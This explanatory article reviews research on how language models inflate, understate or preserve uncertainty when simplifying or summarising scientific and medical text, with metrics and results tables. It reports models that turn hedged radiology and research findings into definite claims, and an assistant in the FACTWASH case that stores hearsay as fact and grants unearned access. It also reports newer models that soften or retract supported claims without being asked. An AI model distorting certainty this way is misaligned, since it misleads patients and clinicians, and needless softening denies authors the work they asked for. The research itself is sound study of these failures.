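# Does an AI drop its uncertainty when it simplifies an explanation for lay readers?

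## What uncertainty does an explanation carry, and how can it be lost?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can turn technical material into everyday language. A patient might ask what a scan report means, or a student might ask for a new study in terms a twelve-year-old could follow. The reply has to keep the meaning while changing most of the words, and that meaning includes how certain the claims are. Researchers and doctors write that a drug "may" help, that a result held in one group of patients, or that nobody has yet tested the long-term effects. If the simpler version leaves out these qualifications, the reader won't know how far to trust the claim.

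The loss of uncertainty in explanations is a problem older than AI. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes a dossier on Iraq's weapons that the British government published in 2002. The secret assessments behind the dossier contained warnings about the limits of the intelligence. The public version removed those warnings or left them unclear. A later inquiry called this a serious weakness, though it found no deliberate distortion.

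### One finding, three versions

Take an invented result about an invented migraine tablet, drug T. A specialist journal might report it like this:

> In 120 adults aged 40 to 65 with chronic migraine, 12 weeks of drug T gave a mean of two fewer headache days per month than placebo. These data suggest that drug T may reduce headache frequency in this population, and the investigators are 80% certain of this conclusion. The trial did not assess efficacy or safety beyond 12 weeks.

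A version for lay readers can keep all of that:

> A new tablet may help people who often have migraines. In a study of 120 such adults aged 40 to 65, those who took it for 12 weeks had two fewer headache days a month on average than those who took a dummy pill. The researchers are 80% certain that the tablet reduces headaches in people like these. Nobody knows yet whether it still works or is still safe after 12 weeks.

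Or it can lose it:

> A new tablet reduces migraines. Research shows that people who take it have far fewer headaches.

Readers can use four things in the first two versions to judge how far to trust the claim. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "probably". A confidence level states how certain the claim is, here as a percentage. A scope limit states which people, times or things the finding covers. A known unknown is something the speaker or researchers in the field know they do not know.

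| | Specialist | Lay, uncertainty kept | Lay, uncertainty lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "suggest", "may" | "may" | none |
| Confidence level | "80% certain" | "80% certain" | none |
| Scope limit | 120 adults aged 40 to 65 with chronic migraine; 12 weeks | the same, with "frequent migraines" | none; "people" |
| Known unknown | efficacy and safety beyond 12 weeks | "Nobody knows yet whether it still works" | none |

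The second version is longer than the third, but its words are about as easy. An explanation can therefore use plain language and still include the uncertainty, at least for a finding this simple, though this takes more space.

The second version also follows *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) wrote for the European Food Safety Authority. They advise communicators to imply neither more nor less certainty than the scientists did, in headlines as well as in the text, and to state the population, place and period that a conclusion covers. They prefer "80% certain" to "80% probability" because readers easily mistake a probability for a frequency. In the example, "80% probability" might lead a reader to think the tablet works for 80% of patients.

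The 80% expresses uncertainty about the claim itself, which van der Bles and colleagues call direct uncertainty. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the underlying evidence, such as whether everything rests on one small trial. Medicine has formal certainty-of-evidence ratings for this second kind. Van der Bles and colleagues also rank nine ways of expressing direct uncertainty, from most to least precise. The list starts with a full probability distribution and passes through ranges, fixed categories and words like "probably" to a bare admission that one might be wrong. The eighth is no mention of uncertainty, and the ninth is an explicit denial that any exists. A simpler text can move some way down this scale and still be honest. The third version of the migraine finding ranks eighth because it doesn't mention uncertainty at all.

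### How the uncertainty goes missing

The simplest way to lose uncertainty is to delete the hedge. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a small language model, Qwen3 (8B), paraphrased a sentence from a radiology report. The original mentioned increased empty space behind a patient's breastbone and offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation among others. The paraphrase kept every medical term but attributed the space to the disease. A doctor who relied on it might start treating a condition that the report had raised only as a possibility.

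A stronger verb can also remove uncertainty, and the change is harder to notice. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which computer systems rewrote medical abstracts for the public. Its scheme for replacing difficult words gives "indicate" as an example of a word that writers can often replace with "show". Whether the replacement is harmless depends on the sentence, as two examples in *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* illustrate. In the first, an empty cell in a table "indicates" that the researchers did not use a certain query, and "shows" would mean the same. In the second, the absence of one protein from certain cells "indicates" that another protein is necessary for a signal, which is an inference that "shows" would present as demonstrated.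 Because the same word can express doubt in one sentence and not in another, a count of hedging words is a poor guide to how much doubt a text expresses.

Explanations tend to lose a claim's scope through changes in grammar. A generic makes a claim about a whole category without stating a quantity, as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events", an example from Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) in *Generics in science communication*. They point out that "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" could refer to some people, many or all. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) adds a change of tense. "Had fewer headaches" describes the people in the study, while "have fewer headaches" applies to everyone now. A further step turns the description into advice ("people with migraine should take drug T"). None of these changes removes a word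 like "may", so a search for missing hedges would not find them.

A simplified explanation can also leave out a limitation entirely, sometimes because the instructions allow it. The competition run by Ondov and colleagues built on a collection of abstracts that human writers had put into plain language. According to *Adapting Biomedical Abstracts into Plain language using Large Language Models* (2025), those writers were told to write at an eighth-grade reading level and omit statistical figures such as p-values, and they were allowed to drop complex sentences. Writers following these guidelines could easily cut a limitation stated in a long, qualified sentence, and a system trained on their work may learn to do the same.

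The last way to lose uncertainty information is to replace a number with a vague word. Studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Rewriting "80% certain" as "possible" would leave many readers about half as certain as the researchers were. Hart and colleagues therefore tell communicators never to convert a numerical probability into words alone. The rewrite to "possible" makes the text sound less certain than its source, so an explanation can lose uncertainty information by understating certainty as well as by overstating it.

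### Sounding sure, being right and being calibrated

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) measures this as decisiveness, the probability from 0 to 1 that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. If readers give 0.60 to "drug T may reduce headaches" and 0.95 to "drug T reduces headaches", rewriting the first as the second raises decisiveness by 0.35.

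Certainty distortion is a change in how certain a text sounds between a source and a rewrite meant to keep its meaning. Certainty inflation is distortion that makes the rewrite sound more certain. Belem and colleagues have a judge compare each source directly with its rewrite, then report the share of pairs that show distortion and the share that show inflation. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their sources, 15 sound less certain and 55 sound the same, the distortion rate is 45% and the inflation rate is 30%.

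A rewrite can be true and still express more confidence than its source supports. A later trial with 10,000 patients might confirm that drug T reduces headaches, but the rewrite would still have added 0.35 of confidence that its source did not support.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, so it has to be measured over many answers. If a model labels 100 answers "80% certain" and 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

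Faithful calibration leaves correctness out. It is agreement between how sure a model's wording sounds and how sure the model is by some internal measure. Yona and colleagues ask the model the same question 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the first. If nine do, the model's confidence in that claim is 1 − 9/20 = 0.55. For an answer that makes *n* claims the score is

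faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

where the sum runs over the claims. Say a model writes: "Drug T is a tablet. It starts to work within two weeks." The first claim has decisiveness 1 and confidence 1, a gap of zero. The second has decisiveness 0.95 and confidence 0.55, a gap of 0.40. The average gap is 0.20 and the score 0.80. Adding "I think, but I'm not sure" to the second claim might bring its decisiveness down to 0.50, and the score rises to 0.975. Needless hedging costs as much as missing hedging: had the model written that drug T "may be" a tablet, the score would have fallen.

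A score near 0.5 is worse than it looks, because a model that states everything without hedging still gets 0.5 if its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

A model can do perfectly on one kind of calibration and fail completely on the other. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20, without hedging, has a perfect faithfulness score and no correct answers. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models and found that techniques for matching confidence to accuracy can make faithful calibration worse.

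Neither is quite the right standard for a rewrite, which should preserve the source's level of certainty. If the source says statins "may reduce" strokes, a model that writes "statins reduce strokes" distorts it, even if the model has every reason to be sure that statins work and is accurately expressing its own confidence.

### Four tasks that look alike

People ask for "a simple explanation" of several different things, and the request determines what counts as a loss.

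| Task | Starts from | What may go | Compare the result with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | a text | the original wording | the text |
| Simplifying | a text | hard words and hard grammar | the text |
| Summarising | a longer text | most of the detail | the claims that remain, and their conditions |
| Answering for an audience | a question | no fixed rule | the evidence, the model's own confidence, or its answer to an expert |

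Simplification is rewriting a text to make it easier to read while keeping its meaning. *On the Ethical Considerations of Text Simplification* (2022) notes that splitting sentences and explaining ideas can lengthen a text, whereas a summary is meant to limit length. A plain-language summary, a short account of research for readers without training in the field, both simplifies and shortens. Ondov and colleagues make the same distinction between two competitions. In theirs, entrants had to rewrite a text sentence by sentence, much like translation, and preserve as much as possible. In the other, BioLaySumm, entrants write one short lay paragraph about a whole article and are expected to leave out most of the information.

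A summary may therefore leave out a limitation to meet its word limit, and one has to ask whether the limitation mattered more than what stayed. A sentence-by-sentence simplification doesn't need to leave anything out for length. The third version of the migraine finding mixes the two cases because it is both simpler and far shorter than the second. A fair test of simplification would hold the length constant.

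Answering a question is even further from simplifying an existing text. *ELI-Why* (2025) examined explanations that models such as GPT-4 wrote for readers at different educational levels, using measures such as length and reading ease. These explanations have no source text, so certainty inflation in the strict sense cannot occur. One can compare the answer for a child with the answer for a graduate, but the two will usually differ in content as well as tone, and a claim that appears in only one of them has no counterpart to compare it with.

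How often a model changes the certainty of a finding depends on the task, so a rate from one task is at best weak evidence about another. Belem and colleagues asked one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rewrite the same set of scientific findings in two ways. It changed the expressed certainty in 48% of cases when asked for a paraphrase and in 75% when asked for a newspaper-style version.

### Hedges that nobody needs

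Radiologists have argued about hedging for over a century, and they use the word as a criticism. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, quotes a definition of hedging as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment" and contrasts this with the proper expression of uncertainty, which tells the referring doctor what is in doubt. Research on language models uses "hedge" neutrally, for both evasion and proper expressions of uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues list politeness, deference to a superior and the wish to avoid blame as motives for hedging, alongside real doubt.

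Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, gives examples of how radiologists express uncertainty. "Almost certainly absent" is useful because it commits the radiologist to a view while allowing a small chance that it is wrong. With "Clinical correlation recommended", the radiologist asks the doctor to interpret the scan in light of the patient's condition, which the doctor would do anyway. In one survey, 28% of clinicians and 26% of radiologists thought this phrase was meaningless, a hedge or a way to shift responsibility. Brady's rule, borrowed from an earlier writer, is "Get off the fence or explain why you are on it".

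Some hedging appears to be only a matter of wording. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* reassessed the language of reports on suspected appendicitis against fixed levels of certainty, without re-examining the scans. The share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%, so a little under a quarter of the indecision came from imprecise language, and the rest remained once the language was clear. These reports cover one condition, and the proportion could be quite different in research abstracts.

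Removing a hedge doesn't always remove uncertainty. Deleting "clinical correlation recommended" doesn't change how likely the disease sounds, but deleting "possibly" before a diagnosis makes it sound more likely. Any measure that treats every increase in expressed certainty as a distortion will count some good edits as errors.

Whether a caveat is useful also depends on the reader. Brady objects to writing "no radiographically visible signs of disease" instead of "normal", arguing that any referring doctor knows what an X-ray can and cannot detect. But patients increasingly read their own reports, and many of them don't know this. For them, the phrase contains a real limit of the test, but they would need plainer words to understand it.

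## Does a model make a text sound more certain when it rewrites it?

Models often make a text sound more certain when they rewrite it, but how often depends on the kind of rewrite. Belem and colleagues gave five language models single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, asked for rewrites, and compared how certain each rewrite sounded with its source. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. But simplifying a medical sentence, the task closest to a lay explanation, changed certainty less often on average than plain paraphrasing did, and about a third as often as rewriting a finding as news.

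### How to measure a change in certainty

Let c(x) be the expressed certainty of a text x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The certainty difference between a source and its rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Over N pairs of source and rewrite, the distortion rate is then

distortion rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[δ ≠ 0]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Changing the condition to δ > 0 gives the inflation rate, and changing it to δ < 0 gives the rate of downward shifts. All of these rates measure how often certainty changes, but not by how much.

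Estimating c is the hard part. Earlier classifiers, trained on human ratings of certainty, score one text at a time. To test them, Belem and colleagues had two large models edit 400 scientific findings to produce a more certain, a less certain and an equally certain version of each. The classifiers detected falls in certainty but mostly missed rises. On a scale where the largest possible change is 2, one classifier gave a median change of −1.03 for the less certain versions and only 0.04 for the more certain ones. Another gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested the importance" of the liver in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Ordinary scientific sentences already score so close to the maximum that the score can hardly rise.

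The researchers therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the source and the rewrite directly. The model saw them as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was which. It first wrote out what made each text sound certain or uncertain, then picked one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. The researchers then asked again with the order reversed, because a model's answer can depend on which text comes first. If both answers favoured the same text by different amounts, the weaker answer counted. If they favoured opposite texts, the pair was counted separately as "inconsistent", which happened with between 7% and 18% of pairs in the science tasks.

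An early version of the judge, with three possible answers instead of five, detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. Of 100 pairs meant to match in certainty, it rated only 62 as ties, gave contradictory answers on 25, and reported a shift in 13, nine of them upward. Some of those 13 shifts may be real, since the three researchers who checked such pairs by hand also agreed poorly about them. Even so, a distortion rate of 12% or 13% is close to what this kind of comparison can produce when hardly anything has changed.

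People find the comparison hard too. In a check of the final judge, 129 American adults with university degrees each compared 20 of 240 pairs from the paraphrasing and news tasks. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was about 0.25. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with only 0.34 between the average annotator's answers and the average of everyone else's. So the judge is a better guide than a random reader to how readers in general will take a text, but that is a modest standard when readers disagree this much. None of the 240 pairs came from the simplification task, so nobody has compared the judge with human readers on that task.

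### Four tasks, five models

The science sentences were 397 findings from SPICED, a dataset that matches research findings with news reports about them. The medical sentences came from chest X-ray reports in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The researchers picked 400 that sounded uncertain and 400 that sounded certain. The models, mostly small and inexpensive, were GPT-5.4 nano (GPT-5 nano in some of the paper's tables), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 (8B) and Llama 3.3 (70B). The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than their source.

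| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |
| Average | 50.6 | 64.3 | 29.7 | 20.7 |

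Simplifying radiology sentences changed their certainty in 12.5% to 26.8% of cases. For every model except Gemini, simplifying changed certainty less often than paraphrasing the same sentences did, and GPT-5.4 nano's rate is low enough that judge errors alone could explain it. The last column has the lowest numbers in the table, but it should have the highest if simple wording were enough to remove uncertainty.

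But the prompts differed in more than reading level. The radiology paraphrase prompt only asked the models to paraphrase the sentence, while the simplification prompt also told them to preserve all clinical information, add no interpretations and leave out nothing medically important. Belem and colleagues found in the science tasks that such instructions reduce distortion, so the extra instructions may account for the whole difference. The simplification prompt also asked for simpler, clearer language and less jargon without mentioning a patient, although the paper describes the task as writing for one. These figures show that a model can usually put a medical sentence into easy words without changing its certainty, but not what happens when a patient simply asks what a report means.

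The gap between science and medicine calls for the same caution, because the prompts also differed. Unlike the radiology prompt, the prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that can't reuse "these results suggest" has to find another phrase that expresses the same degree of certainty. The news prompt called for a sentence that a New York Times journalist might publish and didn't include an instruction to keep the meaning.

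Most of the shifts were also small. When only pairs in which the judge called one text "clearly" more certain are counted, the distortion rate for news falls from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Many of the other shifts are about as small as "we show" becoming "we demonstrate", and readers may not care about those.

### Which way the certainty moves

Averaged over the two tasks in each field, the models raised and lowered certainty in these percentages of rewrites:

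| Model | Science, raised | Science, lowered | Radiology, raised | Radiology, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.0 | 21.9 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.9 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 33.4 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 33.5 | 33.1 | 12.3 | 19.9 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on radiology. Llama was the one clear exception, since it was balanced on science and lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology. But the radiology result depends on the measuring tool. When Belem and colleagues rescored the radiology paraphrases with the better of the older classifiers, Llama raised certainty in 11.8%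 of cases and lowered it in 1.2%.

The paper gives separate judge figures for radiology paraphrasing for three of the models, and removing these from the averages above leaves the figures for simplification alone. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in about 8% of simplified sentences and lowered it in about 4.5%. The figures were about 12% and 8% for Claude, and about 16% and 11% for Gemini. These models therefore raised certainty more often than they lowered it, by a ratio of roughly three to two or a little more. The older classifier detected fewer changes, but a larger share of them were rises. Across six models, certainty rose in 3.0% to 5.9% of simplified sentences and fell in 0.1% to 1.4%. That classifier was worse at detecting rises than falls in the controlled test, so this weakness is unlikely to explain why it found more rises.

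Simplifying a radiology report sometimes makes it sound more certain, but not always. One radiologist described an area of the lung as "concerning for pneumonia", and the simplified version described it as "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". In another report, a heart outline that "appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size", which removes both the hedge and the information that the heart was at the upper limit of normal. A third report mentioned a patch in the right lung that might be real or an artifact, and the simplified version kept that doubt, saying it was "unclear whether this is a genuine finding or an artifact". The older classifier scored this faithful sentence as much more certain than its source, while the judge scored it as slightly less certain.

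The science rewrites often made a claim stronger by changing its verb. In one original, a factor "appears to be" important in doctors' decisions about antibiotics, but in the rewrite the decision "is heavily influenced" by it. Gemini's news version of a finding about cell membranes turned a correlation into a cause by changing a property that "is correlated with" a channel's behaviour into one that "directly dictates" it. GPT-5.4 nano distorted claims less in the news task, partly because it kept the researchers' first-person wording ("our results show"), while Claude and Gemini switched to openings such as "Scientists have discovered".

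Models might appear to raise certainty only because many source sentences are hedged, which leaves more room to increase certainty than to reduce it. To check, Belem and colleagues used a statistical model to rank all the source sentences by certainty from pairwise comparisons, then compared the most certain quarter with the least certain quarter. In the science data, every model but Llama raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the uncertain sentences and lowered it in only 10% to 35% of the certain ones. In radiology, the models raised certainty in 25% to 30% of the uncertain sentences, and all but Llama lowered it in fewer than 16% of the certain ones. If limited room at the ends of the scale were the only cause, the rates in both directions would have been similar, because the two groups were the same size.

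Claude and Gemini even raised certainty in about 20% of the science findings that were already stated confidently. In one study, three in four participants "perceived" that some alcohol advertisements broke the advertising code. Claude wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as breaking it, which presents their opinion as fact.

### Length and the style of news

Hedges take up words, so a model that shortens a sentence may drop them just to save space. Belem and colleagues found that this explains only part of the inflation in certainty. In a regression that accounted for length, the model used and how closely the meaning matched, shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty, but news rewriting also raised the odds. Among rewrites within one word of the source's length, about 45% to 55% of the news sentences from several models still sounded more certain than their sources.

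SPICED contains real news reports of the same findings, so the researchers ran the same judge on those too. It found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human texts, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions. The comparison is loose because the journalists worked from whole papers and press releases, followed different instructions, and often had an editor. Still, the gap makes it hard to explain the models' rate as ordinary journalistic practice. It doesn't show whether models learned this from journalism, which is discussed later.

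### Rewriting a rewrite

Text often passes through a model more than once, as when someone pastes a summary into a chatbot and asks for something simpler. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times in a row and comparing every version with the original. Nearly all of the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed.

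One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning fluid around the lungs. In later versions the effusions "may be present", and finally they "are present". In another chain of rewrites, the wording about a patch changed from "could represent an early pneumonia" to "suggested by" and then to "evidenced by". Each change is small enough to pass as a fair paraphrase, but together they remove the doubt. Once a sentence had become more certain than its source, it rarely went back, while sentences that had become less certain were more likely to later become more certain than the source. The radiology sources also contained about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the science sources (4.84 against 1.54), so there was more hedging to lose in each round, although the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

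AI assistants that store notes about their users rewrite text in a similar way and then act on the result. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes an assistant that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", stores the promotion as a dated fact, and later gives Alice access she never had. Ordinary checks for factual accuracy miss this because the claim is unchanged. According to *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), 55% of stored notes drawn from conversational hearsay lost the information that the claim was tentative or second-hand, compared with 7% of notes drawn from business email. The difference may be because email contains less hearsay.

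*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese medical videos with shortened versions and found that conversational hedges tended to disappear, while formal ones became slightly more common. Lay explanations usually express doubt casually, with phrases such as "we're not really sure". If the finding holds more widely, an explanation that kept its uncertainty at first could lose it when somebody asks for a shorter version.

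### Larger models and less randomness

Larger models did somewhat better, at least in some families. Belem and colleagues tested bigger versions on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. On news, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a rate of 69.5%, compared with 75.3% for the smaller Gemini. On radiology, all three Claude models had rates between 27% and 29%.

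The GPT models behaved differently. The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46.1% of its news rewrites, slightly more than the nano version did, but it raised certainty in only 15.1% and lowered it in 31%, the reverse of the usual bias. GPT-5.4 mini also lowered certainty more often than it raised it on news, and it had the lowest distortion rates of all eight models. The older classifier put the GPT models in the same order, which is evidence against the possibility that GPT-5.4 mini, which was also the judge, favoured its own writing.

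The researchers also tested greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word instead of choosing with some randomness. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional shifts were toward greater certainty. Chance therefore doesn't explain the inflated wording, which seems to be what these models are most likely to write.

All of these runs took place between March and May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The judge scored no simplification task for the larger models that Belem and colleagues did test.

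### Whole documents

Readers seldom ask a model to rewrite just one sentence, and Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts. The models paraphrased and summarised 500 research abstracts from 2020, and paraphrased and simplified the full findings sections of 800 chest X-ray reports. This time, the simplification prompt specified that the reader was a patient with no medical background. The judge matched each claim or sentence in the output with its counterpart in the source, then compared their certainty.

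In the abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims, and raised it roughly three to twelve times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences, and two of the five models, Qwen and Llama, showed no real tendency to raise it more often than lower it, or the reverse. Even at that rate, between 11% and 26% of rewritten reports would contain at least one shift if the shifts fell at random, because the reports averaged about six sentences.

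The drop from the single-sentence results is partly due to how the sentences were chosen. Half of the single radiology sentences were picked because they sounded uncertain, while most sentences in a full report are unhedged observations such as "the right lung is clear". The evidence that the judge is reliable is also weaker here. The researchers checked it on 160 altered radiology sentences, but they used the same sentences to improve its prompt, and they built no such set for the abstracts. A claim that the model left out has no counterpart to compare, so a deleted warning doesn't count as distortion.

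### A harsher result from hospital records

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, ran the closest independent test, and their results look much worse. They collected 1,200 hospital documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and marked 9,184 places where a phrase such as "possible" or "cannot exclude" qualifies a medical finding. Each phrase belongs to one of five levels, from certainly absent to something to check. Three models then wrote a short handover summary for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient.

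The models' patient versions kept 33% to 48% of the findings, and their clinician summaries kept 50% to 55%. Among the findings that remained, the patient versions preserved the original level of certainty in only 34% to 39% of cases, compared with 43% to 46% for the clinician summaries. Nearly all the measured errors made findings sound more certain. The patient versions removed the qualifying phrase and stated the finding as definite in 43% to 45% of the retained findings, and added doubt in 2% or fewer.

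Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It turned 45% of retained findings into definite statements in the patient versions that Du and colleagues scored, but raised certainty in only about 12% of the simplified sentences that Belem and colleagues scored. Part of the gap arises because nearly two thirds of the marked findings expressed some doubt, compared with half of the single sentences. A model also has far more freedom when rewriting a long document than when rewriting one sentence with instructions to omit nothing.

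The scoring probably also explains some of this. Du and colleagues built their benchmark from a list of 91 clinical phrases. A patient version might put "cannot exclude pneumonia" as "we can't tell from the scan whether you have pneumonia", and matching against a fixed list could easily miss the remaining doubt. The patient versions would then seem to lose more uncertainty than they do, and more than clinician summaries that repeat the standard phrases. Reviewers who checked the source annotations by hand found 82% of them correct, which leaves room for error there too. The shift toward greater certainty agrees with most of what Belem and colleagues found. The claim that writing for patients is riskier than other rewriting is less secure, because the two tasks differed in length and purpose as well as in reader.

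### When the request is to be careful

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when instructed to correct only the grammar, but the study did not measure certainty separately. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into use. That fits with models removing hedges from the papers they help write, but authors' habits may have changed for other reasons.

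The newest models can err in the opposite direction. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They tracked what happened to each of the authors' claims and looked for added caveats that nothing in the source supported. When the request was only to polish the paragraph, none of the models added such caveats beyond the level of the originals. Six models that also went through more detailed tests softened just 3% to 11% of claims when polishing. (These measures track weakening, so they can't tell us how often polishing made a claim stronger.)

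A request to make the paragraph "hold up under peer review" changed the results. GPT-4o softened 15% of the claims and GPT-6 Astra softened 38%. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9%, writing that the evidence did not establish them. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. When the request was only for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra still softened 31% and retracted 6.6%.

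One of the papers found that lay summaries in the journal eLife are simplified more than others. GPT-6 Astra replaced this claim with a statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", even though readability scores had confirmed it. But many of its other changes were improvements. Two doctoral students compared a sample of 58 claims with the full papers and agreed that GPT-6 Astra had altered 48 of them. Both students considered 28 of those changes justified, mostly because the authors had overstated their results, and 10 unnecessary.

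## Do AI summaries of research claim more than the studies found?

Summaries by several of the most popular language models of early 2025 regularly claimed more than the studies had. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee report this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, for which they collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. The overstatement mostly came from widening a claim's scope, so that a result about the people in one trial became a statement about people in general. A summary can do this and still keep every "may", so this problem differs from the changes in certainty that Belem and colleagues measured.

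### Three ways to widen a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts, half from general medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two coders labelled each source text and summary "generalised" if at least one of its claims about results took one of three forms, and "restricted" otherwise. A third coder, who didn't know where the summaries came from, labelled 100 texts and mostly agreed with the others (kappa 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

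One way a summary can overclaim is by turning a specific result into a generic statement. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety that was not in the trial's stated conclusion.

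AI summaries can also overstate a study's findings by putting them in the present tense. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

The last way a summary can overclaim is by adding advice. One study stated that its findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" but did not say what anyone should do. Claude 2 wrote in its summary that these communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs".

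The coffee summary opened with "The results suggest" and the one about government communicators opened with "The findings suggest", so both models used hedged wording even though they broadened the claims.

Verb tense matters more in this coding than the three forms might imply. The paper defines generics as present-tense, so a text that contains one also contains a present-tense claim. The paper breaks down the shifts for eight sets of summaries by the older models. In all eight, the number of summaries that generalised a restricted source exactly equals the number that moved from past to present tense. The headline rates therefore mostly measure how often a model reported a result in the present tense when the abstract used the past.

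### How often each model did it

The fullest comparison uses the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already made a generalised claim. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries made such a claim for each of three requests.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
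| Llama 2 (70B) | 51 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |

Subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already generalised gives what the paper calls overall overgeneralisation. For the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it ranges from 26% (DeepSeek, plain request) to 73% (Llama 3.3, told to avoid inaccuracies). Claude 2 produced one fewer generalised summary than there were generalised abstracts. The newer models rarely narrowed claims. With a plain request, for example, Llama 3.3 widened the claims of 71 abstracts and narrowed those of two.

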